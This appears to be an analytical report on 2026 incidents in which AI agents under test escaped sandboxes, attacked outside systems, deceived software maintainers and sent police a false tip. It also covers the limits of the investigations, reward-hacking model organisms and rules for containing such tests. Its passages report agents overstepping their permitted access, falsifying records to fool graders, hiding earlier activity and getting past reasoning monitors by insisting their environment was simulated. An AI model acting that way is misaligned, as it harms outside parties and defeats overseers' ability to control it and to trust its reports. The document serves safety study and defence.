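The evidence came largely from resampling, in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw and watched whether its actions changed. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely affected what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding transcript. These copies were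 much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. That difference is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, although the model's reasoning does not show whether it knew the truth at any particular moment.

When Anthropic restarted the research model that had stopped its attack, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its earlier good behaviour may have been luck. The results for Opus 4.7 were somewhat better. It had assumed that a real company was a permitted target because it could reach the company and the name matched. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

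There is still a good case that the testers were at fault. Anthropic maintains that none of these incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. Irregular argues that the incidents show nothing notable about any particular model, since most leading models would have found the website easy to break into. This is a fair point about ability, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real.

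OpenAI blamed both its security and its models. It described its agents' behaviour as misaligned and traced part of it to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding system became more frequent, and the training reinforced them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights the finding that OpenAI had in effect rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A fault in the model can therefore also be the result of a developer's error months before the test.

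In the technical report quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, AISI says it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. AISI nevertheless calls the behaviour deceptive and says the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. Anthropic found no such concealment in its own four incidents, and its September assessment does not cover the AISI incident.

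The two readings are compatible. An open connection explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, and the model's faults help explain why it attacked that computer. Testers can check a connection much more reliably than a model's character. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a risk of misconduct this severe. Anthropic later simulated the PyPI incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so even this test is a poor guide to what they would do to a real target.

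### How the incidents came to light

| Incident | When it happened | When the testers found it | When they told those affected | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 10–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By September | September |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Not stated | By July 29 | By August 4 | August 4 |
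| AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | GitHub before publication; others not dated | By August 4 |
| Philadelphia police | July 18 | Not stated | October 7 | October 9 |

OpenAI had repeated warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, and investigators then found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the flaws it knew about, notified the software's maker and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had a new message board.

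The people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the earlier observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response.

Hugging Face discovered the attack first. It cut off the intruders on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had collected, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

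Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The two affected organisations that it could reach at first had noticed nothing. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been unable to abandon its task and had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

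Anthropic's tests showed a weakness in that kind of automatic review. Its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the PyPI incident because they too accepted Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new system for blocking actions as they happen did catch such behaviour reliably.

AISI responded the fastest, stopping the runs and isolating the machines within about an hour of the alert. But the alert came three days into the test, and it came from general security monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the agents. AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users they had contacted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that GitHub confirmed the agents had broken its terms of service. OpenAI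 learned of its model's part on August 3, six days after the alert.

The Philadelphia police waited much longer. Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police put the delay at two months and called it unacceptable. The delay did no harm because the tip went to spam. If the tip had been more convincing, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

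METR (2026) also checked its own tests. By the end of August it had found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders, though it had completed only an initial scan.

### What outside investigators could see

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding to know more about what had happened. OpenAI promised a technical report, which it published on August 26 together with the independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

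Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They also spoke at some length with nine researchers. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. They could not run the research model that had led the attack, and they had to ask OpenAI for data because they had no direct access to its systems.

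The investigators had little choice but to use AI agents for much of the reading, because a single transcript could be millions of words long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The investigators report that the agents made mistakes, including one that overlooked a large amount of data, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They could not rule out deliberate deception. The transcripts were not entirely reliable, since about 7% contained records falsified by the agents under investigation. All the falsifications they found were small experiments, apparently meant to deceive the grader rather than people.

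OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. The inquiry therefore did not cover the first message boards in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its remedies were adequate.

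The company could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut details of how the research model had been trained. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they indicate otherwise.

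The main objection to such terms is that the company under investigation decides what outsiders may examine. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the period was narrow. She also notes that OpenAI's own report omits the prompt it gave the agents and has less technical detail than Hugging Face's earlier report. Wijk and colleagues describe the prompt's instructions but do not print them.

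They also provide the best support for the objection. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, an investigator who depends on being invited back is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.

The written terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR are broader. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. In mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic was giving METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees have.

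METR's next review of Anthropic's work followed the older pattern. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have edited their review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. The review, published on October 20, is separate from the promised investigation of the incidents. By early December 2026, METR appears to have published neither that investigation nor the review of the British incident that AISI said in August it intended to arrange. The detailed accounts of those incidents therefore still come from the organisations that ran the tests or supplied the models.

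## How to weigh the risk of an experiment against what it teaches

The case for running a dangerous test rests on four premises:

1. The result could change a decision.
2. No safer experiment would teach as much.
3. The expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit.
4. The risk falls fairly on the people who bear it.

Testers who can defend all four premises have a good reason to go ahead, and a critic needs to refute only one. The premises also need different evidence. For example, whether a result could change a decision depends on who will read it, while the expected harm depends on the model, the sandbox and the number of runs.

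A similar scheme exists for deciding which tests a regulator may demand from AI companies. Irregular's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* summarises a paper in *Science* that sets out three conditions for an evaluation. It should be suitable, meaning that it gives meaningful information about the risk; necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test would work as well; and balanced, meaning that the information justifies the burden. These conditions closely match the first three premises, but the burdens that Irregular lists fall on the developer, such as computing power and disruption to a product. If harm to outside parties is counted too, somebody also has to ask why those parties should bear it.

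### Whether the result could change a decision

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much a decision improves, on average, when the people making it know a result beforehand. If every possible result would lead to the same action, the information has no value.

Consider again Juniper, the imaginary model that an institute tests for self-replication. Suppose that releasing Juniper would do $20 million of good if it cannot replicate and $100 million of damage if it can, and that the two are equally likely. Without a test, release would do $40 million of net damage on average, so a responsible developer would not release it. Now suppose a thorough test has a 95% chance of revealing the ability if Juniper has it. The test finds nothing in 52.5% of cases. In those cases, the chance that Juniper can replicate is below 5%, and releasing it does about $14.3 million of good on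 average. The test is therefore worth 52.5% of $14.3 million, or about $7.5 million.

A weak test, with only a 20% chance of revealing the ability, is worth nothing. If it finds nothing, the chance that Juniper can replicate is still 44%, so the developer should keep Juniper back just as before. The institute would have put the dental clinic at risk for no benefit. Testers who weaken a test to make it safer can therefore make it worthless, and sometimes they would do better not to run it.

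These calculations assume that the decision-maker cares about the damage. A developer that expected to profit from the release and pay for none of the harm might release Juniper whatever the institute found. This is one reason to have someone other than the developer make the decision. METR has long held that if an AI system brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the company that created it should not decide alone whether to release it.

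Knowing in advance which result would stop a release also helps. In a 2023 interview in Asterisk, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, the interviewer asked Beth Barnes how her testing team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, would decide that a model was too dangerous. Barnes replied that the team was still working that out as it drafted its standards. That was an honest answer in a very new field, but without an agreed threshold, a test's value depends on the judgment of whoever reads the result.

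This part of the argument is now weaker for self-replication, because a successful test no longer triggers stricter safeguards at Anthropic or delays a release at OpenAI. The result might still matter to a server rental company that wants to know what to look for, or to an institute choosing a sandbox for its next test. Testers who justify an experiment this way should be able to name who would use the result and for what decision.

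Nobody can predict which decisions a discovery will affect, so basic science might never have got far under this rule. That is a good argument for exempting research that endangers nobody else. It is much weaker for an experiment that may harm strangers, who would be taking a definite risk for an indefinite benefit. In biology, a report published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly recommends that research with pandemic risks have "high-probability benefits for public health", though it acknowledges that such benefits are hard to assess.

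### Whether a safer experiment would do

Almost any change of method changes the question an experiment answers, so a researcher can always say that no substitute exists. *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans, 2018) raises this problem with an American rule on pathogen research, under which the test is whether a less risky method could address "the same question". Evans, a philosopher, doubts that any experiment would fail such a test and proposes comparing experiments by the goals they serve. An analysis for the US government found gain-of-function research uniquely useful for only nine of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research, and for three of 13 in coronavirus research.

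The same reasoning applies to AI. Only a test on the live internet can show what an agent would do there, but that knowledge is useful for making decisions, such as whether to release a model, and a weaker test may be enough for that. AISI gave its agents internet access partly so that they could download tools. Storing the tools inside the sandbox would have met that need without letting the agents reach any software maintainers, although it would have been less like a real attacker's working conditions.

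Anthropic published a more ambitious substitute in August 2026. The company suspected that its incidents and OpenAI's were partly caused by reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. Models sometimes earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. If training rewards cheating often enough, a model might learn to do whatever gets a high score, even attacking a stranger's computer. Testing this directly would mean training such a model and putting it in a real hacking test, which would be reckless.

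Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model but gave it nothing real to attack. They trained it in 80 of the company's own environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. They then put it through scenarios based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. Whenever the model issued a command, another language model simulated the computer's reply. The commands never ran, so the model could not break out of a sandbox or harm an outside party.

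After training on flawed environments, a model nicknamed Hacker-Opus broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked the simulated systems of other companies. In one scenario, it was told that it had real internet access and that nothing outside the exercise was in scope. It described an outside company's systems as real, then attacked them anyway. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model never made an unauthorised attack before that training. None of the public Claude models that Anthropic put through the same simulations misbehaved to the same degree.

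Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no visible grader to satisfy, so ordinary tests of its behaviour would probably have missed the problem. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to sabotage research. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents. This result is useful to Anthropic, which has to keep deciding how much to spend on finding and repairing flawed training tasks. During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April, the company flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

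Simulation, however, limits what an experiment can show. Because the second model invented the replies, it also determined whether an attack succeeded. The experiment therefore measured which attacks Hacker-Opus would attempt, but gives little evidence of whether they would have worked on a real server. Simulated tools can replace real ones in a test of behaviour, but they are a poor substitute in a test of capability. An institute that wants to know whether Juniper can start a working copy of itself needs to test this on a real machine.

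A model may also behave differently if it notices that its environment is not real, which is why Anthropic (2026) is cautious about its simulated replica of the PyPI incident. Hacker-Opus provides somewhat better evidence because it called a target real and attacked it anyway, although a model may not believe what it writes about its surroundings.

The most serious loss in relying on simulation is that it contains only what its designers thought of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. The August scenarios were much more realistic, largely because two real accidents had supplied the details. A developer that used only simulations would learn a good deal about known dangers but would depend on others to discover new ones.

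The substitute also carried risk. Simulated tools made the tests safe, but the training had already produced a model that would attack strangers, and someone now has to guard or delete its weights.

### The arithmetic of expected harm

Suppose that a single run reaches an outside party with probability *q*. The chance that it does not is 1 − *q*, and the chance that none of *N* independent runs does is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

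1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

A risk that looks negligible in one run can become large over a long series. The table shows this for one invented value of *q* and for rates taken from the 2026 incidents.

| Chance per run | Number of runs | Chance that at least one run reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (invented) | 1,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 (invented) | 10,000 | about 63% |
| 6 in 141,006 (Anthropic's first search) | 10,000 | about 35% |
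| 10 in 122 (AISI, all models) | 10 | about 57% |
| 9 in 43 (AISI, Mythos 5 only) | 10 | about 90% |
| 1 in 35 (AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only) | 10 | about 25% |

The real rates come from very different situations. Anthropic counted runs in which a model broke into real systems through a connection that was supposed to be closed, while AISI counted any out-of-scope action on an internet connection it had opened itself. AISI's overall rate is also a poor guide to any particular model, because Mythos 5 took all of the out-of-scope actions and the other five models took none in 44 runs. An institute that relied on the overall rate would greatly underestimate the danger of testing Mythos 5 and probably overestimate the danger of testing the rest.

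The formula holds only if the runs are independent, meaning that an accident in one doesn't change the chance of an accident in another. A shared cause breaks this condition. Suppose testers accidentally leave the internet connection open in one series of tests out of a hundred, and each run in such a series has a 1% chance of reaching an outsider. The average chance per run is still 1 in 10,000, but a series of 1,000 runs now has only about a 1% chance of an accident, down from 10%, because accidents can't happen in the other 99 series. In a series with the open connection, an accident is almost certain and about ten runs will reach outsiders, so the expected number of accidents across all series is the same.

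The four incidents that Anthropic assessed fit this pattern, since all happened in Irregular's exercises. A long record of tests without incident is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because even a thousand such tests on one correctly configured network reveal very little about what will happen on the next network.

Agents can also influence one another, as they did at AISI and OpenAI. This is worse because it causes more accidents as well as clustering them together. If agents can communicate, doubling the number of agents may more than double the danger.

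*q* also changes from one model to the next. AISI judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and that estimate may well have been correct at the time. But AISI concedes that it did not revisit the judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

Past frequencies are even less informative about a first catastrophe. If *n* independent runs pass without an accident, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that *q*, the chance of an accident per run, is below about 3/*n*. To keep the total risk of a 10,000-run series below 1%, they need a *q* of about one in a million. Establishing this from experience alone would take about three million clean runs, and the model would be obsolete before they finished.

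Reaching an outsider is only the first step towards serious harm. Biologists have faced the same two-step calculation. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) start from an estimate of two accidental infections per 1,000 years of work in American laboratories of the second-highest safety level. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. They cite models that put the chance of an outbreak from one accidental influenza infection at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of roughly 1% to 11% that the programme starts an outbreak, which is a wide range but one that draws on years of records.

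For AI, the second step is mostly guesswork. Suppose the institute tests Juniper 1,000 times with a *q* of 1 in 10,000, so it should expect 0.1 accidents. If an ordinary accident costs $100,000, the expected harm is $10,000, far less than the test's value of $7.5 million. If one accident in a thousand turns into a disaster costing $10 billion, the expected harm rises by $1 million, and the test is still worth running. If one in a hundred does, the expected harm rises to about $10 million, and the institute should cancel the test.

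The whole decision therefore depends on whether disasters make up 0.1% or 1% of accidents, and no data can settle that. Even thirty accidents without a disaster would rule out only rates above about 10%. Axios' *The two-sided risks of lab-enhanced viruses* (2021) notes the same scarcity of hard data on both the risks and the benefits of gain-of-function research. COVID-19 did not end the dispute over that research. Imperiale and Casadevall concluded in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) that the pandemic had validated some of each side's arguments and raised questions about others.

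The calculation is still useful because it shows which number matters most. The institute will learn little by refining its estimate of an ordinary accident, and can do much more by limiting the damage a single accident could cause, for instance by testing on a network where an agent could reach only a few machines. Such a limit makes the test safer whether the true share of disasters is 0.1% or 1%.

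### Who bears the risk

A test can be unfair even when its benefits outweigh its harms. If the developer collects the $7.5 million and the clinic loses a week of appointments, the clinic has a legitimate complaint despite the net benefit.

Research ethics traditionally protects research subjects. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, point out that it has paid little attention to laboratory accidents, which have largely been treated as a matter of workers' health. An escaped influenza strain could harm millions of people who were never subjects of the experiment. They therefore apply several principles of the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors, to gain-of-function research. The research must promise results that benefit society and that no other method can provide,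 and the risk must be proportionate to the humanitarian benefit.

These conditions overlap with the first three premises, but requiring a benefit to society is stricter than the first premise. A test that lets a company release a product two weeks early changes a decision, but it may not benefit society much.

Evans and colleagues do not rely on the best-known principle of the Nuremberg Code, the voluntary consent of the subject. They could hardly do so, since nobody can get consent from everyone who might catch a virus. AI testers likewise cannot get consent from everyone who has a computer on the internet. Without consent, protecting people depends more on the Code's other conditions.

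*Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health, adds an explicit principle of justice. A risky experiment is harder to justify if the danger falls on some people more than others, if it falls on people unlikely to benefit, or if those harmed receive no compensation. Selgelid also considers how manageable the risks are, and treats all these principles as matters of degree. An experiment can do well on one principle and badly on another, and a very important experiment may justify risks that would otherwise be too hard to manage.

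AISI's hacking test does fairly well on social benefit, because a public institute ran it to learn what criminals could do with the models and published what went wrong. The test does worse on alternatives, because AISI could have tightened network controls and kept much of the realism. Its record on proportionality is mixed, because AISI found no resulting harm but several near misses. The test also raises a question of justice, because everyone may gain from better knowledge of the models, but the maintainers of one open-source project had to fend off a campaign of deception.

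The test that led Claude to submit a false tip to the Philadelphia police is much harder to justify. The harm was slight, but the researchers had little need to take the risk, since they would probably have learned almost as much by using saved copies of the web pages. The police and the families of murder victims had nothing in particular to gain from the test.

Testers have the most control over compensation. An institute that promised in advance to pay for any damage would treat the clinic more fairly, and it would have a financial reason to improve the sandbox because the clinic's losses would come out of its own budget. But no institute could pay for a $10 billion disaster, and money would not make up for some kinds of harm. For risks on that scale, fairness depends on who had a say in the decision.

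### How far the comparison with pathogens goes

The comparison with biology best fits experiments like Hacker-Opus. After its special training, the model would do things it had not done before, just as an engineered virus can spread in ways its natural ancestor could not. In both fields, the label "gain of function" is too broad to help much. Lipsitch and Galvani observe that biologists routinely use gain-of-function methods and that the concern is the particular function gained. In a reply to the forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, one reader makes the same point by calling all technological development gain-of-function research on matter.

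Most capability tests resemble the study of a virus that already circulates in nature. Lipsitch and Galvani do not ask for extra scrutiny of that work. The comparison fits best when the public can already use the model, because the danger then exists outside the laboratory whether or not anyone measures it. An unreleased model falls between a circulating virus and a newly created one. The test does not create the model's abilities, but so far they exist only on the developer's computers, and a failed sandbox could release them for the first time.

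Another difference from biology is that AI companies release their models to very large numbers of customers soon after testing them, whereas laboratories do not plan to distribute the influenza they engineer. This makes it more urgent to learn from tests before release, so the case for testing AI is stronger than the pathogen debate would suggest.

So far, AI agents have been easier to stop than pathogens. An agent running on a company's hosted model stops when the company cuts off access, whereas a virus that leaves the laboratory spreads on its own and cannot be switched off. This advantage would largely disappear if an agent copied its own weights to machines that the developer did not control. The comparison with pathogens therefore fits tests of self-replication best.

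In another respect, AI is harder to contain than a laboratory virus, because an agent with a difficult task may search its surroundings for weak points. Hacking tests reward that persistence. Laboratory accident rates depend mainly on the people and the equipment, but the accident rate of an AI test also depends on the agent's goal. A sandbox that has held an agent with easy tasks for a year may therefore fail on the first day the agent works on a harder one.

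### How researchers have defended their own tests

ARC, whose testing team later became METR, made one of the earliest public cases for running such experiments. The team argued that dangerous AI might cause harm very quickly, so it was not good enough, in METR's words, to "wait and see". Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC tested whether the model could acquire resources and replicate on its own, and found early versions ineffective at doing so. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), published a few days after the release, covers tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

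Critics objected that the test used ordinary cloud servers and involved people who did not know about it. Defenders replied that OpenAI was about to give the same model to the public with much less supervision. They said the test added very little risk compared with the release and might reveal a danger in time.

For GPT-4 this was a good argument, but it holds only if the model is going to be released anyway and the test is no more dangerous than the release. OpenAI's hacking test of July 2026 met neither condition for most of its agents, which ran on an unreleased model with less protection and monitoring than OpenAI's products have. A test like this may be the most dangerous thing anyone has yet done with the model.

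Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, argued for deliberately building misaligned models. They worried most about AI systems that deceive their developers, for example by performing well in training in order to be released and then pursuing another goal. In their view, there was hardly any strong empirical evidence about such failures. If existing models do not show a failure, researchers can either wait until one does or produce the failure in the laboratory. In a later talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger added that deliberately misaligned models could serve as test cases for arguments that an AI system is safe.

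The approach has had some success. In a retrospective comment on *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader wrote that this class of experiment had "proved very fruitful". Another reader doubted that such models, at least in their early stages, give strong evidence of what will happen elsewhere. The doubt is reasonable, because if researchers train a model to deceive and it does, they learn that the training worked. They can still use the model to test detection methods, but they learn nothing about how likely deception is to arise by accident.

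Hacker-Opus, which Hubinger helped to create, partly meets this objection. The researchers let it cheat on ordinary training tasks, and the attacks appeared as a side effect, without anyone training it to attack. This makes the result stronger evidence about real training. It also makes the experiment harder to control, because researchers know less in advance about the bad behaviour they will get when they leave more of it to training.

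### Whether it matters that others will do it anyway

Researchers sometimes defend a dangerous experiment by saying that someone else will build the capability anyway. That prediction is often right, since companies keep making models more capable whether or not anyone tests them.

One more experiment adds risk even if other institutes are running similar ones. If ten institutes each run a replication test with a 10% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 65%. An eleventh institute raises it to about 69%. Lipsitch and Galvani argue in CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) that the likelihood of an accident multiplies as the number of laboratories working on dangerous viruses grows. A clinic harmed by one institute's test loses just as much even if another institute would have put a different clinic at risk.

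The argument that someone else will run the experiment anyway can undermine the case for running it. If another institute is about to run the same experiment and will share the result, waiting provides almost the same information at no extra risk. Running it a second time is worthwhile only if the other institute would keep its result secret, do the work badly or finish too late. If secrecy is the problem, an agreement to share results might be a simpler solution.

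The first group to run an experiment also influences what others do. Lipsitch and Galvani warn that publishing the details of an engineered virus makes similar work easier for laboratories with weaker safety rules. Likewise, an AI institute that announces a successful escape and releases its tools may lead competitors to do the work it said they would do anyway. That prediction would then be true because of the experiment, so it could not justify it.

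The argument does work when a careful experiment replaces a careless one, or gives defenders time to prepare for an ability that is about to become widespread. Both are claims about particular people and dates that testers can support with evidence, for example by showing that a model with public weights will reach the same level within months, or that another group has agreed to cancel its own test. These reasons support measuring abilities that will arrive anyway. They give much less support to training a model to be better at escaping than any existing model.

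In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes suggests that tests could weaken the "others will do it" argument among AI developers. Barnes expects that if somebody builds a catastrophically dangerous system, it will probably be because they thought it was safe or felt that a competitor was about to do something just as dangerous. A trustworthy test could correct a mistaken belief that a system is safe. It could ease the worry about competitors only if they all accepted the same test and had reason to believe that a bad result would stop all of them.

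## Conditions for running a dangerous test

Before the summer of 2026, researchers who had decided that a dangerous test was worth running had little common practice to guide how they ran it. That July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that an international network of government institutes had finished its first best-practice document. The announcement came two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. By October, Google and Meta had also reported incidents, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Companies and governments were by then writing their own rules.

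Anthropic wrote its rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and it also follows them internally. OpenAI and AISI changed their own procedures. In the United States, the standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The Australian government followed in November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which is mainly for the senior staff who authorise tests of hacking ability.

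| Source of the rules | Internet access | Watching and halting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Off by default; exceptions agreed with Anthropic | A monitor ends the run and alerts a person |
| OpenAI | Off for high-risk work, except for a cached service that some tasks need | Staff pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
| AISI | Tighter controls than in July | Monitoring while the test runs |
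| NIST, NSA and CISA | Approved addresses only, where possible, through a monitored gateway | Automatic enforcement and a way to end activity quickly |
| *Securing AI testing environments* | Study beforehand how an agent could misuse it | An emergency shutdown that staff have tested |

### Justifying internet access

An agent that goes out of scope can damage only the test equipment if its sandbox is closed, but it can damage anyone's equipment if it has an internet connection. In most of the 2026 incidents, the connection was already open. Testers therefore need a reason to give an agent internet access.

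Under Anthropic's rules, a test's only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. A tester who needs more access must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope. Showing that internet access would make the test more realistic is not enough. Anthropic did not always meet this standard itself, so it switched off live internet access in its own tests in October.

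For high-risk work, OpenAI now blocks both direct connections and indirect ones, such as the shared service its agents used in July. The US agencies recommend a compromise in which agents can reach only a list of approved addresses. This greatly reduces the number of strangers an agent can reach, but a site on the list can still become the victim, and many AI researchers would have included Hugging Face.

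### Isolating the environment and checking it

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, so one wrong setting was enough to expose outsiders. OpenAI now runs high-risk code inside virtual machines with two sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and another around the whole computing cluster. Two layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each layer fails in one run in 1,000, both fail together in one run in a million when the failures are unrelated, but in one run in 1,000 when both depend on the same faulty settings file.

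NIST, NSA and CISA advise designers to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes. They recommend giving an agent access only to what its task requires. The same reasoning applies to passwords and access keys. Anthropic wants testers to keep the keys to its models outside the sandbox, and the Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. An agent that finds a permanent password can use it for months, perhaps from another machine.

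Anthropic also requires a check of the isolation before every evaluation, which would probably have revealed the open connection in Irregular's exercises. In a basic check, which takes minutes, a small program inside the sandbox tries to connect to the outside, and the test goes ahead only if it can't connect.

Most of these rules come from hacking tests, so a team that studies self-replication has to add to them. As a starting point, the US agencies ask testers to look especially for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. In a replication test, the team therefore has to know about every machine the agent can reach that could run a copy.

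### Confirming that the task can be solved honestly

Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because an agent that cannot finish its task often looks for another way. The trouble at OpenAI began with unsolvable tasks. OpenAI describes a training run on May 8 in which an agent was unintentionally given an impossible task. It had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. After working on the task for a long time, the agent tried to get online through the service that supplied its software.

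The simplest way to check that a task can be solved is to keep a worked solution and replay it before each series of runs. This also reveals whether a target has gone offline since the last series. The check is harder for tasks that no model has solved, and testers often learn the most about a new model from those tasks. Testers can reduce the danger by giving the agent an acceptable way to give up. For example, they can let it report that it is stuck and score that report no worse than any other failure. OpenAI discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the Hugging Face incident.

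An agent told to escape a sandbox with no intended way out may keep searching until it reaches something the testers overlooked. The Oxford and AISI benchmark avoids this problem because its planted weaknesses let the agent succeed without touching the outer layer of containment that protects everyone else.

How long an agent can reason also affects the risk. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the improvised message board the longer they reasoned, and it had let some of them reason far more than its products allow. A short limit would have been safer but would also have hidden abilities that appear only with long reasoning. A team could raise the limit in steps and read the records before each increase.

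### Stating the scope as an instruction

Anthropic's rules require every prompt to state which targets and actions are permitted and where the network boundary lies. Anthropic also tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the second sentence becomes false. A model that notices the error has to guess what else in the prompt is untrue, including whether the computers it can see are real.

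Some evidence suggests that instructions can help keep a model within the scope of a test. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack systems outside the scope of a hacking exercise. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its usual level when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's coding product, which encourage it to stay within bounds. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result does not show how much the instructions contributed.

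Even a reduction of that size would leave some accidents in a long series of runs. If better instructions cut Mythos 5's rate of out-of-scope runs at AISI to a hundredth, from 21% to 0.21%, about two runs in a series of 1,000 would still go out of scope. The Australian guidance therefore warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's rules require a closed sandbox as well as clear instructions. Clear instructions help an agent that would otherwise misunderstand its task, but they do much less to restrain one that is looking for an excuse, as many of OpenAI's agents were.

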